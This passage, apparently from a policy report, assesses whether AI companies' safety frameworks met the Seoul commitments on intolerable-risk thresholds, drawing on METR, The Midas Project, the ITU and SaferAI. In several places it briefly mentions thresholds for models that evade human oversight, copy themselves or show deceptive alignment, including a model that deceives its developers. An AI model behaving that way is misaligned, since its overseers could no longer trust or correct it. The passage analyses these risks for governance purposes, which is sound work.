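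The defence also depends on how "frontier model" is defined. NVIDIA defines it as a model that "exceeds" the most advanced models in existence, while the Seoul text also includes models that match them. The difference matters most for companies close behind the leaders, which could release highly capable models for years without ever having a frontier model under NVIDIA's definition.

A company's distance from the frontier can also change quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A company that is behind today therefore can't count on being behind next year. If it waited until it caught up to write its safety rules, it would be writing them just as it wanted to release its new model.

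How well the defence fits each of the six companies depends on how its best model at the time compared with the leading models. GLM-5.2's place in Epoch AI's table shows that Zhipu.ai was still developing and releasing general-purpose models two years after Seoul, though it does not by itself make GLM-5.2 a frontier model. Zhipu.ai therefore has a weaker case for having no plan at all than a company that had left the field would have.

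### Rules that now require a framework

Some developers now have a statutory duty that overlaps with the voluntary Seoul promise. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to write a frontier AI framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it prominently on their websites. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

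The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to METR, Measure 4.1 of the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. The Seoul text similarly requires that someone can assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Under the code, at least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from listing only dangers that its model already poses and leaving open what it would do about worse ones. Measure 4.1 covers what a framework contains but does not itself require the company to publish the framework.

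Both sets of rules have affected what xAI publishes. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) says it complies with the Californian law and adopts the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It therefore replaced the draft's threshold of more than 100 deaths with death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and kept the threshold for damage at over $1 billion. In a version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) groups risks under terms from the EU code and adds harmful manipulation. It also commits to proceed with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

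xAI was already publishing, though, and there is less evidence that regulation has moved companies that were not. The EU code was available when METR compiled its December 2025 edition, which has no new publishers. That edition came too early to test the Californian law, which took effect a month later and does not bind smaller signatories.

Mistral AI is the only signatory headquartered in the EU, which makes it the obvious test of the European rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks it last among the companies graded and contrasts this with the EU's leading role in regulation. The index covers much more than safety frameworks, so the ranking does not show whether Mistral has written one to satisfy the code.

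## Which frameworks defined thresholds of intolerable risk

Nine of the eleven safety frameworks that were public by 10 February 2025 contained a capability threshold of some kind. Six of those nine also had conditions for halting both the deployment and the development of a model. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the companies had promised in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". How many of them did so depends on what a company has to add to a capability threshold for it to count as a threshold of intolerable risk.

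### What METR found in the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which of nine components each company's framework contains. The December 2025 edition lists capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks (all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA), conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. By then several companies had replaced the text that was public at the February 2025 deadline, so the edition covers version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and xAI's first final version.

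The March 2025 edition is a better guide to where companies stood at the deadline. In it, METR found thresholds in the same nine frameworks, but conditions for halting deployment in eight and for halting development in seven. The later edition adds xAI to the companies that would halt deployment and NVIDIA to those that would halt development. The March figures include NVIDIA, which published after the deadline. Excluding it reduces the total from twelve frameworks to eleven but leaves the other counts unchanged, because METR found none of these three elements in NVIDIA's first document.

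For most companies, the text METR quoted in March was already public on 10 February. OpenAI still had its 2023 beta, Google DeepMind had issued its second version on 4 February, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is labelled "Version 1". Anthropic's case is less certain because METR linked to its policy as it stood in March, so some of the wording may date from a few weeks after the deadline.

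METR counts xAI among the nine, although xAI's draft of 10 February had only placeholder thresholds (xAI, 2025), as did the copy of 20 February that METR used. A stricter count would exclude xAI because it only planned to set thresholds later, leaving eight of eleven.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had a threshold and conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon had a threshold and a condition for halting deployment, but METR found no condition for halting development. Magic had a threshold and a condition for halting development, but METR found none for halting deployment. The finding about Magic is debatable, because the company also wrote that mitigations "will be required" before wide release if its tests for dangerous capabilities are positive. Naver had a condition for halting deployment but no threshold, and Cohere had neither a threshold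 nor a halt condition.

METR's table shows only whether an element is present. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which Buhl and colleagues submitted on 5 February 2025, describes what a good framework contains. It summarises the thinking of companies, governments and researchers on identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. G42, Microsoft and Amazon had probably not yet published their frameworks by that date, so the paper cannot be used to count which companies delivered. It does show that signatories had guidance to draw on, although it came too late to help a company that started writing that week. The paper calls the frameworks "novel and rapidly developing", which is a reason for some patience with how companies worded their thresholds.

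### When a capability threshold marks an intolerable risk

A capability threshold covers only what a model can do, whereas an intolerable-risk threshold is the level of harm a company would refuse to accept once its safeguards are in place. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people a year would use a model to try to make a biological weapon, and that its help raises each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The model then adds 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 expected attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If safeguards block 99 per cent of the help, the figure falls to 0.0002, or one every 5,000 years. The underlying model is equally capable in both cases, so it falls on the same side of a capability threshold. Comparing the model with that threshold therefore doesn't show whether one attack every 5,000 years is acceptable, or whether the safeguards really block 99 per cent of the help.

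The difference is even clearer with thresholds for automated AI research. Amazon's threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Automating research harms nobody directly, but companies watch for it because it could bring other dangerous capabilities sooner. Meta has no separate threshold for it but considers it when assessing other capabilities.

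*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes two kinds of threshold besides capability thresholds and limits on the likelihood and size of harm. Compute thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model. Outcome-based thresholds start from an intolerable outcome and depend on whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to it. The Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise for now, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than computing power is.

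The Forum defines capability thresholds as abilities that may pose an unacceptable risk without mitigations. This is close to what the companies promised in Seoul, but a company must also say what would count as adequate mitigation and what it will do if it cannot achieve that. A halt condition meets the second requirement.

Companies defined adequate mitigation in different ways. OpenAI and Microsoft said that risk should not exceed "medium" once safeguards are in place, and Meta set the limit at "moderate". Anthropic and G42 described how well the safeguards must work. Anthropic must show through testing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and the second of G42's four safeguard levels should stop even a determined person from reliably obtaining weapons advice. Google DeepMind left the decision to an internal governance body, which must approve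 a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate) before general release. Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards" that would prevent users from drawing out the dangerous capability.

A named level shows what a company will accept. Microsoft's "medium" level for weapons covers a model that gives someone with a relevant doctorate some help in developing a known threat. Microsoft is therefore willing to release a model that still gives experts this much help after mitigation. This comes close to defining tolerable harm, although Microsoft attaches no probability or number of deaths to it.

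A company could instead decide first how much risk is acceptable, then work out the level of capability at which ordinary safeguards would no longer keep the risk that low. But METR notes that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's AI website, reports that several participants in talks at the Paris summit pointed out that translating between risk and capability is also hard.

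### How the companies wrote their thresholds

The table compares the twelve frameworks, using biological weapons as the example. Several companies group these with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table condenses the wording of METR's March 2025 edition, so it includes NVIDIA's late document.

| Company | Type of threshold | Level for biological weapons | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
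| Anthropic | Capability levels, each with required safeguards | Significant help for people with basic scientific training | Strengthens safeguards, with interim measures if they are not ready |
| OpenAI | Four risk levels, scored before and after mitigation | "High": someone with basic training could create a threat, or an expert a new one | Deploys only at "medium" or below, develops further only at "high" or below |
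| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Significant help for an attacker with few resources, making mass casualties substantially easier to cause | Releases generally only after approving a safety case |
| Magic | Illustrative capability levels | A non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert a new threat | Adds mitigations before wide release |
| Meta | Harmful outcomes and the scenarios leading to them | People with low or moderate skills could carry out the complex laboratory work for known weapons | Pauses development at the critical level |
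| G42 | Short capability definitions | A beginner in biology could develop a weapon, or the model could help design far more damaging ones | Applies one of four levels of safeguards |
| Microsoft | Four capability levels | "High": meaningful help for someone with a science education making a known weapon, or an expert making a new one | Reduces the risk to "medium" |
| Amazon | One critical level for each risk | A non-expert could reliably produce and use a weapon | Adds safeguards against drawing out the capability |
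| xAI (draft) | Scores on public tests | Example figures only, such as 15% on a virology test | Treats safeguards as adequate only if scores stay within the figures |
| Naver | None | None | Deploys only if safeguards prove effective |
| Cohere | None | None | Protects model weights |
| NVIDIA | None, but a risk score for each hazard | None | Requires committee approval for frontier models |

OpenAI and Microsoft both name their risk levels low, medium, high and critical, and they describe "high" similarly. OpenAI scores each model before and after mitigation. It uses the score after mitigation to decide whether it can deploy the model, because filters reduce the risk from ordinary users. Filters do nothing against theft of the weights, so OpenAI bases its security on the score before mitigation.

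Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie capabilities to the safeguards they require, but crossing Anthropic's threshold does not automatically stop a release. If the required safeguards are not ready, the company promises to act promptly to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" until they are, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve interim measures. METR still credits Anthropic with both halt conditions, though a reader who wants an automatic stop might disagree.

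Meta's design is the furthest from a simple capability threshold. The Forum's brief cites Meta's announcement of 3 February 2025 as its example of the outcome-based approach, so Meta published a few days before the likely date given earlier. Meta lists outcomes such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with limited skills. For each outcome it gives scenarios, for instance that such people can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. If a model appears to uniquely enable one of these scenarios, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other barriers to the catastrophe remain. If none do, Meta will not develop the model further until it has adequate mitigations. If some do, it adds new scenarios and assesses the model again.

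This lets Meta avoid treating every worrying test result as a potential catastrophe, but it also lets the company change a threshold after a model has reached it. The Seoul commitments allow such changes if the company publishes them with its reasons.

G42 and Amazon wrote much less. G42 states generally that safeguards must be stronger when a model "could facilitate" biological threats, which, read literally, would cover almost any competent chatbot. Its separate definition, summarised in the table, is clearer. Amazon has only one sentence on weapons, but it specifies the user, the kind of help and the result.

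Naver relied on case-by-case judgement. It appears to have asked whether a system serves a special purpose and whether it needs safety guardrails, and it wrote that a system meeting both conditions should not be deployed. The Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, allows thresholds based on "deployment contexts", so a generous reader could accept this rule as a threshold, but Naver gave no measure of how much risk would trigger it. Cohere dealt mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which can be grave, but it did not describe a level at which they would become intolerable.

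Some companies set thresholds for some severe risks but not for others. All nine companies in METR's count had a threshold or an example figure for biological weapons, but fewer had one for models that evade human oversight. Google DeepMind had thresholds for deceptive alignment, and OpenAI and Magic covered models that copy themselves. Meta and G42 had no threshold of this kind. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. It said that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present" and promised to keep assessing the risk.

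### Testing three biological-weapons thresholds

The Seoul text calls for thresholds that someone can check. In a hypothetical case, an outside researcher wants to know whether a new model has crossed the thresholds of Anthropic, Amazon and xAI, and has two sets of results. In a trial, 40 per cent of novices who used the model completed a difficult laboratory task, compared with 25 per cent of those who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the tests in xAI's draft, the model scored 30 per cent with its safeguards off and 5 per cent with them on.

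Anthropic described its planned comparison in unusual detail. It would compare what people with basic scientific training could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. The researcher knows roughly what experiment to run, and can see that the novices in the control group should not have access to newer chatbots. But the threshold is the ability to "significantly assist" such people, and Anthropic gave no figure for this. An increase from 25 to 40 per cent may or may not be significant, and completing one task falls far short of making a weapon. The researcher could report that the model helps novices, but not that it has crossed the threshold.

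Amazon's threshold requires a non-expert to be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A 40 per cent success rate on a single task doesn't prove that a model has crossed it. Such proof would be hard to get, because nobody can responsibly run a trial in which novices make and use biological weapons. Evaluators would have to infer a crossing from safer tasks, and Amazon's definition doesn't specify which tasks would be enough.

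A threshold also depends on the baseline used to measure risk. Amazon measures a model's help against "other publicly available research or tools". If these include competitors' chatbots, the baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a better one. A company could then release a dangerous model without crossing its threshold, because a similar model was already available. Meta's requirement that a model "uniquely" enable a scenario has the same problem. Both rules are defensible, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can use an equivalent one, but if every company reasons this way, the risk can grow without anyone crossing a threshold. Anthropic avoids this by using a fixed baseline of 2023.

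xAI's example figure is the easiest to apply. The model scores 5 per cent on the virology test with its safeguards on, which is within the example threshold of 15 per cent. With the safeguards off it scores 30 per cent, which is well over. Since xAI used these figures to judge safeguards, the score of 5 per cent is probably the one that counts, and the model passes. The researcher needs no special judgement to reach this answer, but it has no force, because xAI had not adopted the figure. A low score also shows only that the model declined or failed to answer a particular set of questions. Someone who could get past the safeguards would have the more capable version.

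xAI later set an exact score on a dishonesty test as a condition for deployment, but AI Lab Watch argues that the test has "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment.

OpenAI's assessments show how much judgement a written threshold can require. METR reports that OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models "medium" because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. In February 2025, OpenAI described versions of its deep research tool without mitigations as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such threats, which would have brought them close to the threshold for "high". An outsider with the same test results might have placed them on either side of that threshold.

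The Seoul text does not say who must be able to assess whether a threshold has been breached. If the judgment of a company's own experts is enough, most of the nine thresholds pass; the exceptions are xAI's placeholders and perhaps Magic's illustrations. If an outsider must be able to reach the same answer from test results, none of the three thresholds examined here passes, because Anthropic's and Amazon's depend on undefined words and xAI had not set its own. Although the wording allows the lenient interpretation, the strict one better fits the purpose of publishing the frameworks, which was to *demonstrate* that the companies had kept their promises.

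### The case for qualitative thresholds

Microsoft explicitly defended qualitative thresholds, arguing that they offer flexibility across models and contexts while people are still learning how to assess frontier AI risks. The Forum's comparison with aviation supports this argument. Regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little historical data, may face entirely new kinds of failure, and cannot easily predict how people will use their systems, so any precise probability of catastrophe a company published today would be mostly a guess.

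Test scores are easier to obtain, but they can mislead. GPT-4 scored 82.2 per cent on WMDP-Bio, the biology knowledge test in xAI's draft, yet nearly two years after GPT-4's release, OpenAI still considered a newer system to be only on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices. A company that had set its threshold at 80 per cent on this test would have treated the risk as intolerable far too early. Unlike a fixed score, expert judgement across several kinds of evidence can correct for such a weak test.

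The objection to qualitative wording is that a company can decide what its threshold means after it has seen the results. By then it has a finished model that it wants to release, and it can interpret words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "material" in a way that permits release. The Forum itself argues that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures "may become more ad hoc", and a threshold that depends mainly on such words carries some of the same risk.

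Qualitative thresholds can include numbers other than the probability of a catastrophe. One of Magic's cyberattack examples was a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws by at least a factor of ten. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used a similar reduction for high-impact cyberattacks, compared with the technology of 2024. Such a reduction is difficult to estimate, but experts would at least agree on what they were estimating. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced this with help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to the idea of intolerable risk but harder to test.

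The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) identifies a different weakness, which is that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their possible real-world effects. More precise tests alone would not fix this, because a company also needs to explain why a particular result would put people in danger, as Meta tried to do with its scenarios.

Because tests are uncertain, a company can require stronger safeguards at a test score somewhat below the level at which it believes a model becomes dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks differ in these safety margins. Experts who responded to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) did not agree on what companies should do when a model breaches a threshold, but they widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a system's risk is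 unacceptable.

The science is still immature, which is a good reason not to demand exact probabilities but a weaker reason to leave out the tests a company will use and the results that would make it act, since a company can choose these now and revise them later.

### Signatories by lenient and strict readings

On a lenient reading, nine of the twenty signatories had defined thresholds by 10 February 2025, including eight of the original sixteen. This reading counts any framework, even a draft, that described an ability or test result at which a severe risk would require stronger safeguards.

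Under a stricter standard, a framework must set an actual threshold rather than an illustration or a placeholder. The company must also commit to halting both development and deployment if its safeguards fall short, because a company that would go ahead anyway is tolerating the risk. Six signatories meet this standard, all from the original sixteen.

On a strict reading, at most six frameworks defined these thresholds. The companies also agreed that they should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Meta's scenarios come closest to this. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), noted that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, though OpenAI had revised its framework by then. The Institute also found that Google DeepMind attributed its levels to "ongoing analysis" without giving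 details. A reviewer who treats the explanation as compulsory could therefore fail Google DeepMind and perhaps OpenAI.

The table applies both readings to the position at the deadline, and relies on METR's March 2025 findings for the halt conditions.

| Signatory | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Capability levels with required safeguards and both halt conditions |
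| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Maximum risk levels after mitigation for deployment and development |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Google DeepMind's critical capability levels and both halt conditions |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Specific scenarios and both halt conditions |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Short definitions, but both halt conditions |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Four levels and both halt conditions |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No condition for halting development |
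| Magic | Yes | No | Illustrative levels, and no clear condition for halting deployment |
| xAI | Yes, if a draft counts | No | Example figures only, and no halt condition |
| Naver | Arguable | No | A rule based on how a system is used, with no stated level of risk |
| Cohere | No | No | No threshold or halt condition |
| NVIDIA | No | No | No framework on METR's list until after the deadline |
| IBM and Samsung Electronics | No | No | Documents on other subjects |
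| 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai | No | No | No framework |

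## Verdicts of reviewers who checked the frameworks against the Seoul text

In February 2025 The Midas Project checked the sixteen original signatories against the Seoul promise. It judged that six had fully kept it, four had partly kept it and six had not. The group published these verdicts in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website that also gives companies a letter grade for quality. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

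### How the tracker worked

Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, announced the tracker on the forum LessWrong on the opening day of the Paris summit. A press release followed on 19 February. Johnston planned to update the tracker whenever a company published or changed a framework, so its counts may change. The figures here are from February 2025.

The Midas Project, a campaigning group, described the tracker as a way to stop companies from gaining a good reputation through promises they don't keep. It summarised the Seoul commitment as a promise to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies, and asked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component. The press release does not list the components. The most obvious ones in the Seoul text are the thresholds in paragraph II, the mitigations in paragraph III, and the plan in paragraph IV, including the halt condition,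 for a model that exceeds a threshold.

A company that lacked any one component could not receive the full verdict, however good the rest of its framework was. The Midas Project reported that ten companies "failed to publicly fulfill every component of the Seoul commitment". The ten include the four that had partly kept the promise, so the wording does not mean that all ten had done nothing.

### Which companies passed

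The press release names only Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten companies that fell short. The rest can be inferred with reasonable confidence from METR's list of published frameworks. Six of the original sixteen companies had no framework on the list, which matches the number that had not kept the promise. The four that had partly kept it should then be among the ten that had published. Two of those four are Meta and xAI, and the other two are probably Cohere and Naver, because neither had set a capability threshold.

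| Verdict | Companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met (6) | Probably Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | The publishers that remain after removing the partial cases |
| Partly met (4) | Meta and xAI, probably with Cohere and Naver | Meta and xAI had published but appear among the ten that fell short; Cohere and Naver had no thresholds |
| Not met (6) | Mistral AI, and probably IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai | No safety framework on METR's list |

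The six companies that got an F are probably the six in the bottom row, since a grader has little to assess when a company has no framework.

Ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework, and ten had left at least one component unfulfilled. These are different groups, though the four partial cases belong to both. Most signatories had therefore published a framework, and most had also fallen short.

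The Midas Project left out the four companies that signed late. Three of them (Minimax, 01.AI and NVIDIA) had no framework on METR's list at the deadline, so including them would have made the result look worse. Magic, the fourth, had published a framework, but might have received only a partial verdict because its thresholds were illustrative. Of all twenty signatories, six or seven would have fully kept the promise.

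### Verdicts and grades

Johnston warned readers not to take the grades "too seriously". He called them one opinionated view of the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. The grades are hard to compare between companies because some had had much longer to implement their frameworks. By the deadline, Anthropic had had a framework for almost seventeen months and OpenAI for almost fourteen, so a grader could look at how they had applied it. Amazon appears to have finished its framework the day before the summit, so a grader could judge only the text.

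An earlier complaint by Johnston shows the kind of evidence he had in mind. In January 2025 OpenAI updated its report on the safety tests of its o1 model to explain that outside red-teamers, and the staff who ran the tests required by its framework, had examined a nearly final version, not the one released on 5 December. The report did not cover a further improved version that OpenAI released on 17 December. The company argued that the earlier results still applied because the later changes were small improvements to how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers. Johnston accepted that the practical stakes were low, but objected that OpenAI had updated the report quietly, left the old date on the web page and was already struggling to follow its own framework. Such a complaint could lower OpenAI's grade for implementation, but it does not affect whether the framework contains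 a threshold or a halt condition.

The verdicts were lenient about quality. The Midas Project found that the risk thresholds of all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, were vague and did not cover enough, yet six companies passed, none with a grade above B-. "Fulfilled" therefore meant that a framework contained the promised components, even if they were not good enough to control the risk.

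Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, and a vague threshold arguably fails that condition. A reviewer who enforced it could have arrived at a count lower than six, or even found no company in full compliance. Six is therefore close to the highest count a careful reading allows, unless the reviewer also accepts Meta.

The Midas Project credited many companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing dangers that safety experts had warned about, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously and deceptive alignment. Its verdicts had only three possible outcomes, so they could not show how well the companies did this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve frameworks commit companies to do.

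Johnston was disappointed by both compliance and quality. He described two common hopes for safety frameworks. One was that companies would compete to have the best safety rules in order to attract staff and public trust. The other was that companies would try out different practices and governments could later turn the best ones into law. He saw little urgency or rigour, and thought the policies differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks". That judgement is harsher than METR's comparison supports, because the frameworks also differed in substance, for example in whether a company would halt development as well as deployment.

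### How the ITU used the count

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, repeats the tracker's split of six, four and six in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It concludes that the companies' engagement was uneven.

The ITU cites only the tracker for these figures, so its report is not an independent check. Its summary is also broader than the original finding. Just before giving the count, it mentions that the signatories had pledged to red-team their models and secure the weights. A reader could conclude that only six firms did these things, but The Midas Project's press release is about public policies for evaluating risk. Whether a company has published a framework does not show how well it protects its weights.

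### Why Meta fell short

Meta's verdict is the hardest to explain. A reviewer who relied on METR's findings and required both halt conditions would pass six companies, including Meta but not Amazon. The Midas Project also gave six companies the full verdict, but Meta was not among them and Amazon probably was.

The press release does not say which component Meta lacked. Comparing Meta with the companies that probably passed rules out several explanations.

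Meta published its framework on time and, unlike IBM and Samsung, wrote about the right subject. In version 1.1, Meta writes that the framework is in line with the Seoul commitments and covers its forthcoming models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is how the Seoul text defines frontier AI. Meta also says it aims to keep the risk of catastrophic outcomes "within tolerable levels", which is similar to the Seoul wording on intolerable risk.

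Meta's framework probably also has a halt condition. Even a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *meta frontier ai framework*, acknowledges the company's commitment to stop development.

The thresholds are a more plausible weakness, but other companies had similar ones. Meta's framework lists three outcomes for biological and chemical weapons:

- people with low or moderate skills gain access to known weapons of medium impact
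- highly skilled people gain access to high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents
- highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities

These outcomes are at least as specific as the definitions in G42's framework. The *meta frontier ai framework* post objects that Meta's threshold for cyberattacks seems very high, but it still counts as a threshold. Neither Meta nor G42 had one for models that evade human oversight.

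The remaining component is mitigations, which paragraph III of the Seoul text covers. The same *meta frontier ai framework* post calls Meta's mitigations "not promising", insofar as Meta gives any detail. One of Johnston's own complaints about Meta, made the week the framework came out, was also about a mitigation. Mitigations are therefore the most likely missing component, though the evidence is indirect. The Midas Project may instead have marked Meta down for several smaller weaknesses together, or applied its test less consistently than this comparison assumes.

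The two reviewers could both read Meta's framework correctly and still disagree about it. METR records whether a framework contains certain elements. For example, it defines weight security as the measures a company will take to keep unauthorised people from accessing model weights. A framework can include such measures but qualify them so heavily that a stricter reviewer sees no promise, and Johnston thought Meta's did.

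### The dispute over escape clauses

In the sentence Johnston objected to, Meta says it will limit access to a model to a small number of experts and protect it against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". He thought the words "commercially practicable" reduced the promise to doing what is in Meta's interest, as companies always do. With such a disclaimer, he argued, Meta could just as safely promise a million dollars to anyone who asked. He still saw some value in the statement, because declaring an intention publicly can help turn a practice into a standard.

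The clause is narrower than this criticism suggests. On its most natural reading, it qualifies only the security measures and leaves intact Meta's promise to stop developing a critical-risk model. The security commitment also retains some force, since Meta could hardly call a cheap, routine protection commercially impracticable. But protecting a model against well-funded attackers is expensive, and the most dangerous models are the ones they would most want to steal. The exception is therefore most likely to apply where security is most important. If thieves take the weights of a model that Meta has stopped developing, they can continue the work, and Meta's halt will achieve much less.

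In business contracts, a phrase such as "commercially reasonable" can bind a company because a court can decide what it means. The Seoul commitments have no court or other body to do this, so Meta alone decides what is practicable and does not have to show anyone how it decided.

Google's reservation goes further. In the passage that Johnston quotes, Google says its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It calls the safety of frontier AI a global public good, describes its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and argues that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless applied broadly.

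In a hypothetical case, four companies offer equally capable models, and 100 people a year seek help with a biological weapon, 25 from each company. One company adds safeguards that turn away 99 per cent of the people who come to it.

| What happens | People who still get help |
|---|---|
| One company adds safeguards, and everyone it turns away goes to a competitor | 100 |
| One company adds safeguards, and half of those it turns away give up | About 88 |
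| All four companies add the same safeguards | 1 |

In the first case, the company has paid for safeguards and perhaps lost legitimate customers to competitors without making anyone safer. Google's argument is sound under these conditions. By the deadline, Google could also point out that six of the sixteen companies that made the same promise in Seoul had published no safety framework.

The argument depends on attackers having an equally good alternative. If only one of the four models could give dangerous help, all 100 people would use that model, and its company's safeguards alone would reduce the number who succeed from 100 to 1. The company with the most capable model therefore has the weakest reason to wait for the others.

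Google's argument also does not apply to every kind of severe risk. If Google trains a model that deceives its developers, the danger comes from that model, and better oversight at Google reduces it whatever other companies do. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 covered this risk. Google's reservation is broader than its argument supports, because it applies to the protocols in the framework as a whole, while Google says only that *certain* mitigations lose value without broad adoption.

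If every company adopted Google's position, each could wait for the others to add burdensome safeguards, and none would have to begin. Getting many companies to promise the same thing by the same date was one way to avoid this problem. A signatory that makes its conduct depend on what the others do brings the problem back, especially if it does not say how many companies must act or which ones. A more precise condition would do less damage. For example, Google could have promised to apply a safeguard unless a competitor released an equally capable model without one, and to announce when it relied on that exception. Outsiders could then have checked whether the exception applied.

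Johnston asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether he had missed a passage in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises if others did worse or if keeping them was not in their commercial interest. The commitments contain no such passage. The halt condition in paragraph IV has no exception for competitors' behaviour, and commercial interests appear only as a reason to withhold sensitive information.

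The clause on evolving approaches comes closest to supporting Google. Google could use it to remove a safeguard openly, although the clause, in AGORA's copy, refers to the evolving state of the science, and competitors' behaviour is not a scientific reason. Google's reservation, however, would let it decide not to adopt a protocol without changing the framework, so readers would still see a safeguard that the company was not using. To stay within the Seoul text, Google would have to announce that decision too.

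Meta gives no comparable justification in the sentence that Johnston quotes. The same reasoning could partly support its exception, since expensive security at one company achieves less if thieves can take a similar model from another. But the exception depends on Meta's own costs, not on what its competitors do, so Meta could use it even if every other company had strong security.

Johnston doubted that policies with such disclaimers fulfil a commitment at all. He would accept them as statements of what a company expects to do, like some future safeguards that Anthropic had described as non-binding, if the company labelled them that way. This standard is sensible because it lets a company admit uncertainty without presenting a plan as a promise. By this standard, Google's framework falls short of a full commitment, yet the tracker probably lists Google among the six companies that kept theirs.

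## Scores for the depth of the frameworks against wider standards

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve published safety frameworks between 8 and 34 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. They compared the frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, which set a much higher standard than the Seoul text. A low score means that a company's document is thin or noncommittal by the standards of those industries, not that the company broke its promise.

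The idea of grading frameworks goes back to September 2024, when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F. The paper did not grade any companies. SaferAI's researchers thought that broad criteria such as "robustness" did not specify what a company would have to do to satisfy them, so they wrote narrower ones.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

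The study covers the twelve signatories with a framework on METR's list. It scores each company on 65 criteria in four dimensions, for a total of 780 scores. For each score, the researchers provide the passages behind it, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

| Dimension | Criteria | What a good framework does | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Covers the known risks, looks for unknown ones and explains step by step how harm could happen | 16% |
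| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | Sets a risk tolerance and turns it into thresholds for capabilities and safeguards | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 21 | Specifies mitigations in advance and checks that they keep working | 21% |
| Risk governance | 20 | Says who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it | 20% |

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, however many criteria it has. Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, depending on how fully the framework addresses it. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it. One researcher initially scored governance and another scored the other three dimensions. Two more then checked that the first two had treated all the companies alike.

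The scores do not describe the frameworks as they stood at the deadline. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, xAI's framework of August 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework from September 2025, and a successor to OpenAI's 2023 beta. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its current scores may differ from those here.

### What the twelve companies scored

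| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
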